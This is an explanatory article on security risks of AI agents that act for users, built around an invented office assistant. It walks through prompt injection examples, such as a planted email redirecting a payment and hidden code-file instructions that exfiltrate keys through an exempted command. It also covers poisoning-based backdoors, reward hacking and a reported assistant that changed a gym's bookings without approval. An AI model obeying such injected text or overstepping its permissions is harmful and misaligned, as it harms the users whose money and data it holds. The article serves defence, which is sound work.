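# Security risks of AI agents that act for a user: the observe-orient-decide-act loop, permission limits and action review

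## What an AI agent does and how text can give it orders

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task for a user. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox or a payment service, so the model's output can move money or delete a file. Agents take orders in ordinary language, but they also read emails, web pages and attached documents written by strangers, and the model can follow a sentence in that material as if it were an order. Security specialists use the term prompt injection for text that makes a model follow an instruction that neither its user nor its operator authorised. The operator is whoever sets up the agent, often a software company or an employer.

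The definition of "agent" took some years to settle. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) chose a short one after gathering 211 suggestions from Twitter users: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." LLM stands for large language model, and the goal gives the loop a stopping point. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2025) noted a vaguer definition in press material from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: a system that can work independently on the user's behalf. Willison's definition is more useful for judging an agent's security because it describes the machinery that has to be examined, rather than what a customer gets.

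Personal agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta announced its agent, Muse, on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as booking, buying and negotiating for its user, with a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) for each person. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, were at first open only to subscribers on a $100-a-month plan, but OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. The count of Muse accounts does not separate people who looked at it once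 from people who gave it access to a mailbox and a payment card, so the number at risk is probably smaller, by an unknown amount.

### One cycle of an office assistant

In this invented example, Ruth manages the office of a small firm and uses an AI assistant that reads her mail, keeps her calendar and pays the firm's invoices. The assistant's cycle follows the one that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. Ruth types a request to pay the supplier invoices that arrived this week and put the delivery dates in the calendar.

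1. The harness assembles the text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and enforces rules on them. It puts together the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and Ruth's request. All the text the model has before it at one step, whatever its source, is the context window.

2. The harness sends this text to the model, and the model generates a continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The continuation is either a message to Ruth or a request for a tool call. Here it is a request to search the mailbox for invoices from the past seven days. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet, because the model has only written down what it wants done.

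3. The harness runs the call. It logs in to the mail service with the access Ruth granted and gets back three emails.

4. The harness adds the three emails to the context window, below everything already there. In Codex the new text begins with an exact copy of the old, which lets the system reuse earlier computation and keeps costs down. The window now holds the operator's instructions, Ruth's request, the model's own search request, and the words of three outsiders.

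5. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, which generates its next output: a request to pay the first invoice, with an amount and an account number. The harness passes the payment to the bank and adds the receipt to the window.

The cycle then starts again with the second invoice. It ends when the model produces a message to Ruth instead of another tool call, such as a report that three payments have gone out or a question for her. Bolin mentions that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls for one request before it hands control back. If Ruth then writes again, the harness includes the earlier messages and tool calls in the new text. Willison treats this record as the agent's short-term memory.

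Engineers also use "context window" to mean a limit on length, which Bolin defines as the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can use in one call. When a conversation grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

In this cycle, the model has no direct access to the bank. It writes a request, and ordinary software with that access carries it out. If the model writes a wrong account number in a chat window, it may mislead a reader, but the same error in a payment request sends the firm's money to the wrong place. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) starts from the premise that once an application connects a model to files, email or databases, failures of text generation have effects in the outside world.

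### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Suppose one of Ruth's three emails looks like an invoice but also contains a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to send the payment to a stranger's account. After step 4, that sentence is in the same window as Ruth's request. If the model's next output is a payment request for the stranger's account, and the harness has no rule against it, the harness sends the money.

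The problem got its name before agents of this kind were on sale. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, was told to translate a passage into French but instead followed a command in the passage. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and proposed the term "prompt injection". A prompt is the text given to a model. Developers were building products on GPT-3 by writing an instruction and pasting the customer's text on the end, so the model received both as one continuous string.

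Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. A poorly written program builds these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a username, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can make the database delete a table. Within days, members of the public used prompt injection on a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. They soon had it posting nonsense and political threats.

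The bot's case is an example of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes to the model through its normal input and overrides the operator's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the indirect form, in which the instruction sits in content that the model retrieves while working for somebody else. They observed that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and test applications they built on GPT-4. They found that text invisible to a human reader could steer Bing Chat in the Edge browser, where it could read the page a user had open. An attacker could place the text on a public page and wait for a search to find it, or email it to the victim.

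Greshake and colleagues also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read email, look up personal data and send messages. This was largely a forecast in early 2023. Ruth's assistant fits the description closely, as does any commercial agent whose user has connected a mailbox. An ordinary request, such as asking for the week's invoices, is enough to bring the attacker's words into the agent's context window.

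### Why the model does not keep the two apart

A program can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. In the first post, Willison hoped language models could work the same way, with one channel for instructions and another for the material to work on. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted to having no reliable answer. In April 2023, Willison added a note to the original post saying that the two-channel solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

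The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database has separate operations for commands and data, while a language model has only one, predicting the next token from all the text so far. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it. The model receives that line in the same form as the recruiter's own instruction. The SQL comparison therefore explains how the text gets in, but prompt injection is unlikely to have an equally complete fix.

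David C prefers another old idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a stranger who cannot make payments from the firm's bank account can write to Ruth's assistant, which can, and try to trick it into paying him.

Model makers have tried to separate the text in the context window by wrapping each piece in labels that give it a role, such as operator, user or tool result, and training models to rank the roles by authority. Under this scheme, the model should treat the text of an email as information and never as a command. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models represent these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from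 the model's internal activity. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers gave an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when the labels were removed, and 85% when a label marked everything as the user's words.

In that test, the model identified a passage by its style, and the label had little effect. The test was a single conversation with one fairly small model, though the researchers report the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, they found that the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion between style and label was lowest to 70% where it was highest. They conclude, as David C does, that the boundary the labels are meant to draw does not exist inside the model. The model represents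 text that sounds like the user in much the same way as text labelled as the user's, so an attacker only has to imitate the user's style.

People manage this separation without much thought. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* compares the model to a drive-through worker whose customer orders a burger and then demands the contents of the cash drawer. Both requests come through the same window from the same person, but the worker knows what customers may ask for, so he fills the order and keeps the cash. A language model has only the text to go on. Whether better training could supply that judgement is unsettled. The essay calls prompt injection unsolvable, then says more cautiously in the next paragraph that nobody yet knows how to rule it out in a model that takes commands and untrusted material through one channel.

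### Injection and jailbreaking

Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, although the names are often confused. Willison (2024) complained of people writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In jailbreaking, the user tries to get around the model's rules, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. Ruth would be jailbreaking her assistant if she coaxed it into helping her forge a receipt. When a stranger's email redirects a payment, she is the victim and has broken no rule. Willison defines prompt injection as attacking an application by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as attacking the safety filters in the model itself (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

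Not everyone separates jailbreaks from prompt injections this strictly. Natanzi and Tang distinguish the two but allow that an injection can aim to jailbreak the assistant, as when a planted email tries to talk it out of a safety rule as a step toward another goal. Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as injections, when a user's message imitates a more privileged role. Published figures for "prompt injection" may therefore describe attacks by a user or attacks through malicious text in a document. The second kind is usually more pressing for somebody deciding whether to let an assistant pay invoices.

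### The assistant's cycle as an OODA loop

Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force described decision-making in combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop), repeated as the situation changes. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed using what one already knows. A pilot who completes the cycle faster than an opponent acts on the present situation while the opponent is still reacting to the last one. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was using the phrase by the mid-1970s but still presented the four stages as a straight sequence as late as 1989. The well-known diagram, which adds feedback to the stages, first appeared in the 1990s in Boyd's last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*.

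The four stages fit the office assistant as follows.

| Stage | What happens in the assistant's cycle | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Ruth's emails come back from the mail service and enter the context window | Harness and tools |
| Orient | The model processes the emails together with its instructions, Ruth's request and what it learned in training | Model |
| Decide | The model writes a request to pay an invoice, or a closing message to Ruth | Model |
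| Act | The harness sends the payment, and the receipt becomes the next thing to observe | Harness and tools |

The observe-orient-decide-act loop fits an agent least well at the orient and decide steps. A pilot can pause between the two, but an agent's model does both in a single run, and the harness receives only the output. Ordinary software can therefore intervene before new text enters the context window and before a requested action takes effect.

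Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan applied Boyd's loop to AI agents in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2025. Boyd's pilots tried to get inside an opponent's loop by being quicker, but they argue that an AI agent's adversary is already inside the agent's loop because the agent has to observe what other people write.

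## Finding where an attacker can enter the loop

Schneier and Raghavan's essay offers a way to examine an agent before granting it any permissions. It appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* and on Schneier on Security. Raghavan is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California and the internet company Fastly, and Schneier is a security specialist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School. They start from an assumption in Boyd's loop, that a pilot can trust the instruments. Early AI systems also had trusted sensors and controlled surroundings. An agent that reads email or the web has neither, so Schneier and Raghavan identify the risks at each of the loop's four stages.

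The list describes most risks in only a few words and does not rank them or estimate how often they occur. Ruth can use it to find the places to examine, but not to decide which one deserves most of her time.

### Observing: who wrote what the assistant reads

For the observe stage, Schneier and Raghavan list adversarial examples, prompt injection and sensor spoofing. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misreads it, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it. Sensor spoofing means feeding a device false readings. An office assistant depends on scanned invoices, senders' names and the bank's list of transactions in the same way that a device depends on its sensors. The common weakness is that nothing at this stage authenticates the input. Text is easier to fake than a radar return, which comes from a physical object, because anyone can type a message claiming to be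 from the firm's landlord.

The stage therefore covers more than injection. A forged invoice with no hidden instruction can still cost the firm money, because the assistant may read it correctly and pay it. Schneier and Raghavan make a similar point about hallucination, the tendency of models to produce false statements. Eliminating it would not be enough, since an accurate reading of a corrupt document still leads to a corrupt result. Ruth should ask who could have written each thing the assistant reads, which for most email is anybody, and whether the harness has any way to check.

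Blocking all text from strangers would remove the danger, but also most of the assistant's usefulness, because invoices come from outside the firm. Schneier and Raghavan argue that useful and hostile data reach an agent through the same channel, so the web access that makes it useful also exposes it to attack. This is less of a constraint for Ruth's assistant than for an agent that searches the whole web, because the firm knows its suppliers and could let the assistant read only their messages. A thief who had broken into a supplier's mailbox would still get through.

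### Orienting: what the model learned before it arrived

Orientation draws on the model's training and on everything else in the context window. The risks that Schneier and Raghavan list here are poisoned training data, manipulated context and semantic backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present, and a semantic one responds to a meaning or topic instead of an exact string. Context manipulation can outlast the email that began it: when the harness shortens a long conversation, the summary may carry the planted instruction along. (Stored memory can carry it into later tasks as well.)

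They worry about training because the attack can be delayed. An attacker can publish poisoned text, wait for a developer to collect it, and use the backdoor months or years later, when nobody can trace it to a source. In October 2025 they described a scenario in which planted web content later makes agents leak secret keys.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a version of this attack from start to finish. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens, mostly ordinary web text. About 0.1% of the tokens came from documents they had written to link a trigger to a harmful computer command. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using only clean data: examples of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers,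 and practice on tasks that a program could mark. The imagined attacker could influence only the web text. The researchers tested each agent on about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, with 32 attempts per request, and counted a request as a success if any attempt contained the harmful command.

When the trigger was a kind of file path that a user's own request would naturally contain, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests to the largest model and on 51.9% and 13.1% of requests to the two smaller ones. When the trigger was a rare string that an outsider would have to plant in something the agent reads, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of requests to the largest model. Without a trigger, the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so a buyer who tried the agent on everyday work would see no sign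 of the problem.

Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look stronger than a single try would. If the chance of success were the same for every request, about 8% per try would be enough to produce 92.7%. The poison was also larger than "0.1%" suggests, at roughly half a million documents. When the researchers cut it to 2,500 documents and used the rare string, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of requests in a single training run.

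Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 could not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. However, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. These results therefore do not show how many documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor in an agent that makes payments.

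An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion areas on websites as a feasible route and gives a way to estimate how much planted text survives collection and filtering.

Schneier and Raghavan wrote that later training preserves backdoors, and the results of Hu and colleagues support that claim for this kind of attack. The attack succeeded 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% of the time after the first, second and third rounds of clean training. However, the models were much smaller than those in commercial assistants, and the researchers could only extrapolate from the rise they saw between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

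Ruth cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, and she would find it hard to verify a vendor's assurance that the data is clean. It is more useful for her to ask what, outside the model, would stop a payment if the model had learned to misbehave in response to a particular phrase.

### Deciding and acting

The risks at the decide stage are corruption through fine-tuning, reward hacking and misaligned objectives. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and anyone who can alter those examples can alter the model's choices, including which sources it relies on. In reward hacking, a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. A misaligned objective is an aim that differs from the intended one. Reward hacking and misaligned objectives can both arise without an attacker. For example, an assistant rewarded for clearing the invoice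 queue might learn to pay doubtful invoices because querying them takes longer.

Some risks belong to both orienting and deciding. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted entered through training data and affected the choice of command. It matters little which heading Ruth puts a risk under, as long as she asks about it.

Schneier and Raghavan's January 2026 essay on the drive-through restaurant is also relevant to the decide stage. A worker who is unsure whether to hand over the money can ask the boss, while a language model tends to decide without asking. They attribute the model's overconfidence and eagerness to please to choices in training. They attribute its lack of an "interruption reflex", the human habit of pausing when something feels wrong, to poor engineering. Ruth can test for this by giving the assistant an invoice whose figures do not add up and seeing whether it stops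 to ask her.

At the act stage, the risks are manipulated output, tool confusion and hijacked actions. A model chooses a tool from a written description. It can format its request correctly, but it cannot verify what the tool will do with it. In Schneier and Raghavan's example, a tool that claims to submit a database query might instead copy out the whole database. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside services, and each new tool adds a description that somebody else wrote. Each tool call also relies on the earlier stages being sound. The bank receives a payment request made with Ruth's access, and nothing in the request shows which email prompted it.

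Even a legitimate tool can do more than its owner intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had exempted a common command for testing network connections. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out through that command. Ruth therefore needs to know what each of the assistant's tools can do besides its intended job.

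### Marking which words carry authority

The whole list depends on Schneier and Raghavan's claim that language models cannot mark a token's privileges, that is, record that one word came from Ruth, who may give orders, and another from a stranger, who may not. They briefly dismiss three proposed remedies. If developers put markers around untrusted text, attackers can write the markers too. If developers rank instructions by source, attackers can claim a high rank. If developers use a separate model for untrusted text, attackers have a second target.

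Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions in four levels, with the system's own rules first, followed by the application developer, the user and the results of tool calls. Under their rule, the model works down from the top level, using each level's instructions to narrow the set of acceptable responses. It ignores a level's instructions if they would leave no acceptable response. During training, another model wrote attacks and revised them as GPT-5-Mini improved.

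The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged about 52 attempts per assignment against the trained model and 33 against the original. After such training, claiming a high rank evidently works much less often than Schneier and Raghavan's brief dismissal suggests, but it still works sometimes.

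The model learns this separation in training, and nothing outside the model enforces it. Ye and colleagues point out that a model may resist an injection because it recognises where the text came from or because it recognises a familiar kind of attack. Only recognising the source protects against attacks it has not seen before. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of their improved model, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

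Taken literally, the ranking rule also doesn't cover planted instructions that conflict with no other instruction, because it only settles conflicts. If Ruth asks the assistant to pay an invoice and the email adds that a copy of the receipt should go to another address, no higher-ranked instruction forbids sending the copy.

When Schneier and Raghavan described this kind of mark as missing, some research models already had one. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the step in which a model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An ordinary model gives the word "pay" the same embedding whether Ruth or a stranger wrote it. In ASIDE, the software applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that arrives as data, so the word has two distinct forms, and a stranger cannot choose which one the model receives. Averaged across the tested models,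 which had 7 to 13 billion parameters, attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45% to 36% on another, although the training included no examples of attacks. The software guarantees the mark, but treating marked text as data is a learned habit, which explains why many attacks in the second test still succeeded.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that no amount of training can close the gap completely. If a piece of text is equally likely to be trusted or untrusted, even an ideal observer guessing which it is from the model's internal numbers would have an error rate of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart trusted and untrusted text are inside the model, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the observer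 is wrong 5% of the time. The untrusted text also feeds into the computation that authorises tool calls, and finite training cannot cover the endless ways of encoding the same content.

The formula is standard, so the argument depends heavily on the two kinds of text overlapping. They clearly overlap in an ordinary model's embeddings, since strangers and users share a vocabulary. Deeper in the model, where context has changed the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. With ASIDE's rotation, a shared vocabulary no longer shows that even the embeddings overlap. Pant and colleagues' result also concerns only a perfect guarantee from within the model. They exempt designs that process the two kinds of text separately or leave authorisation to an outside program.

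In October 2025, Schneier and Raghavan wrote that injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs". In their drive-through essay, published in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026, they dropped the "might" but still admitted that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible. The evidence supports that uncertainty better than the firmer claim. Training and built-in marks have both lowered the success rate of injection, but neither has brought it to zero, and the one proof offered does not rule out other designs.

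### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Schneier and Raghavan also argue that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". A Nonny Bunny, a commenter on the essay, objected that this would rule out every system built on human beings, including the shops and hospitals people rely on.

The objection has a well-known mathematical counterpart. In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann considered circuits in which every component sometimes gives the wrong output. According to Leverentz and Thomas's (2018) summary of the lectures, enough redundancy makes the whole circuit reliable. In the simplest case, three components each fail independently with probability p, and the system takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. If each component fails 1% of the time, the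 vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

That improvement depends on the components failing independently. If a single input makes all three fail, the vote fails too, and adding more components of the same kind does not help. Such inputs may rarely occur by chance, but an attacker looks for them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an analysis of a public competition, reports a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked on 21 of 41 target behaviours, across nine models. This shows that different models share weaknesses, but not how often one text would beat several models at once. Participants may also have been drawing on the same well-known techniques.

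Models also fail together when nobody is attacking them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Three models voting on Ruth's payments would therefore offer less protection than the formula implies, and the same caution applies to a second model reviewing the first one's actions.

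Shops and hospitals have other defences besides people checking one another's judgement. In the drive-through essay, Schneier and Raghavan describe three layers of human defence: instinct, social norms, and institutional procedures such as approvals and rules for escalating problems. People still get fooled, as when a man in the 1990s and 2000s telephoned fast-food restaurants claiming to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. But some procedures work even after a person has been deceived. For example, a cashier who believes a con artist cannot open a safe if only the manager has the key.

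*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes the equivalent of that safe for agents. Its authors, from Google, several American universities and other organisations, treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Ordinary software checks every action against a set of rules before it takes effect. This answers much of the objection about foundations, because the system's security no longer depends on the model. But the software must work correctly and be impossible to bypass, and its rules must match what the user wants. The authors call checking that match an open research problem. The model also still makes any decisions the rules leave to it, such as which of two genuine invoices to pay first.

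### Fast, smart and secure

Schneier and Raghavan argue that speed, which gives a pilot an advantage, can harm an agent because a faster loop leaves less time for verification. Their "security trilemma" is that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. A fast, smart agent cannot verify its inputs. A smart, secure agent is slow because it checks everything and AI cannot be trusted to do the checking. A fast, secure agent has deliberately limited abilities. Their example is a drive-through system that handles food orders and refers everything else to a manager.

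They do not derive the trilemma from anything more basic, and in January 2026 they introduced it with the word "probably". Two of its premises are open to dispute. The first is that AI cannot do the checking. When Guo and colleagues had a second copy of their trained model inspect the answers, successful attacks fell from 11.7% of assignments to 7.1%. This check requires another run of the model and adds some security, but it is far from a guarantee.

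The other doubtful premise is that checking must be slow. A person's checking usually is, but a program can compare an account number with the firm's list of suppliers in a fraction of a second. Ruth loses some flexibility, because the assistant cannot pay a supplier who is not yet on the list. Schneier and Raghavan could fairly reply that this is a fast, secure agent with limited abilities. But the check limits only what the assistant may do, not how well it can read a badly scanned invoice in Portuguese. "Smart" in the trilemma covers both the model's ability and the agent's freedom to act, and a firm can restrict that freedom without reducing the model's ability.

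How much harm a delay does also depends on the task. An invoice due in thirty days can wait until Ruth is back from lunch, but an agent that blocks fraudulent card payments has to act as they happen.

The trilemma fairly describes many agents in 2025, whose harnesses passed the model's requests to the tools with few checks, but it is unproven as a general law. A narrower version seems likely to remain true: the more freely an agent may act on what strangers write, the more its security depends on the model's own resistance to attack.

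### What integrity would require

Schneier and Raghavan call for integrity as the remedy. Schneier's *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) gives the word a narrow and a broad meaning. Narrowly, integrity means that nobody has tampered with data in storage or in transit. Someone who changes a bank balance or deletes an allergy from a patient's medical record violates it. Broadly, it means that data is correct from collection through every later use, so an honest typing error can also count as a failure. Schneier's familiar examples of integrity measures include the undo button and restarting a computer to return it to a known good state. His talk *Integrity in a World of AI* divides the subject into the integrity of data, processing, storage and context.

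Schneier and Raghavan want agents to have "semantic integrity", which would mean verifying the agent's interpretation and the context as well as the data. Ruth's firm could verify the data with existing technology. A digital signature on an invoice shows that it came from someone holding the supplier's key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the supplier delivered the goods or that the assistant read the due date correctly.

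Schneier and Raghavan write very little about how to build the broader kind. They accept that signatures, audit logs and checksums (short codes that reveal changes to data) do not cover meaning. They call integrity an architecture that builders must choose from the start, but they name no components for it and no test of whether an agent has it. Schneier's earlier article also leaves its main problems as research questions, including how to measure integrity, how to build sensors whose output people can audit, and how to recover from a breach.

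Another reader of the October essay suggested formal verification as a partial answer. It can prove that a computer program does what it should, provided the programmer has specified the intended meaning. When Ruth asks for this week's invoices to be paid, she means genuine invoices from suppliers the firm owes, each paid once and to the usual account. Her request doesn't state those conditions, and someone would have to write them down before software could check them.

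## Listing what the agent can read, change and send

Writing those conditions down requires knowing everything the assistant can do. Ruth would say that hers reads mail, keeps a calendar and pays invoices, but its mail connection also lets it delete messages. It can also send calendar invitations to people outside the firm, and everything it sends carries her name.

### How a tool turns a misled model into a harmful event

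A model that accepts a false instruction does no damage outside the conversation until it calls a tool. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes tools that read the open web, which make an agent more likely to encounter a planted instruction, from tools that send, pay or edit, which let the agent carry it out.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an email agent asked to summarise a message. This task does not require sending, forwarding or deleting anything. If the agent has tools for those actions while it reads a stranger's message, the user's only protection is that the model might refuse to use them.

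Stein found that tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, mainly because developers downloaded more general-purpose tools, such as ones that operate a web browser. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published in that period and used a language model to sort them by whether they read, analyse or change something. Human checkers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time. Downloads count installations, not use, and Stein could match only about a fifth of the tool packages to download records. About 90% of the downloads were of software-related tools, so the trend is better evidence about programmers than about offices like Ruth's.

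General-purpose tools are also harder to list. One line in an inventory can describe a tool that only pays invoices through the bank's own software, but not a browser with Ruth's passwords, which lets the agent do whatever she can do on every site where she has an account.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the engineer Norm Hardy, gives the standard account of a program misusing authority it legitimately holds. The incident took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The company wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file. Customers could also specify a file for the compiler's debugging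 output. One customer specified the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had permission to change that file, although the customer did not. Hardy explains that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the company, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular request. Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write in the system directory, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to send output there. It could refuse to change the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added.

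Hardy also points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra permission, though nobody had edited it. To find the faulty lines in advance, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Ruth's assistant is in a similar position. It uses her mail login and bank access, but its next action depends on text from both her and whoever wrote to her. The bank's systems detect valid access, as Tymshare's operating system did. Government agencies now use Hardy's term, "confused deputy", for this problem. According to TechInformed, it appears in a scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies also warn that an agent with too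 many privileges can amplify a single compromise.

A stranger's email can have more influence over an assistant than Tymshare's customer had over the compiler. The customer could choose only the file, but the email can affect which tool the assistant picks and how the assistant uses it. Hardy proposed giving programs capabilities, tokens that identify a file and grant permission to use it. This would have solved Tymshare's problem, because a customer without a token for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone can remove the weakness.

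David C advises assuming that a successful injection has the same impact as giving the attacker direct access to the tools. For Ruth, that means imagining a stranger at her desk, logged in to everything the assistant uses, and asking what the stranger would do.

### What to record about each tool

An inventory needs a separate entry for each function the agent can call, because a single entry for "email" would hide the difference between reading a message and deleting it. For each function, Ruth should record what it reads, what it changes, whom it can contact, whose credentials it uses and whether she can undo its effects.

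"What it reads" should include who could have written the material. Some sources are easy to overlook, such as phone notifications and calendars. *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* (Harvey, 2026) describes a demonstration by SafeBreach Labs in which Google's Gemini assistant read the notification of an incoming WhatsApp message, followed instructions hidden in it and sent out the user's data. Similarly, anyone who can send Ruth an invitation can put text in her calendar.

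Iyer and Babu rate a tool as low risk if it only reads or searches, medium if it makes easily reversible changes to the user's own things, and high if its effect is irreversible, is visible to people outside, or transfers something of value. Two people who labelled the same set of tools disagreed over cases such as a calendar tool that could move a legal deadline. They settled these by taking the higher rating, reasoning that an extra check is better than the risk of exposing a dangerous tool.

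Whether an action can be undone matters even when nobody is attacking. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system without approval, to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that it could not reverse the removal. Someone listing the assistant's tools might have written only "books gym classes", but it would have been more useful to write that the assistant could change other people's bookings.

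The credentials show whose authority a misled agent would use. If the assistant sends mail through Ruth's own account, a recipient cannot tell its messages from hers. A separate account would make the assistant's messages recognisable, but would not stop it from sending them.

For Ruth's assistant, the inventory looks like this.

| Tool | What it reads | What it changes | Whom it can reach | Credentials | Can Ruth undo it? |
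|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Messages and attachments from anyone | Nothing | Nobody | Ruth's mail login | Nothing to undo |
| Send mail | Nothing new | Sends a message in Ruth's name | Anyone with an email address | Ruth's mail login | No |
| Delete mail | Nothing new | Removes messages | Nobody | Ruth's mail login | For 30 days |
| Keep calendar | Ruth's appointments, and invitations from anyone | Adds, moves and cancels events | Anyone on the guest list | Ruth's calendar login | Partly, since guests may already have read an invitation |
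| Pay invoice | The bank's receipt | The firm's balance | Any bank account | Ruth's bank access | Only if someone returns the money |

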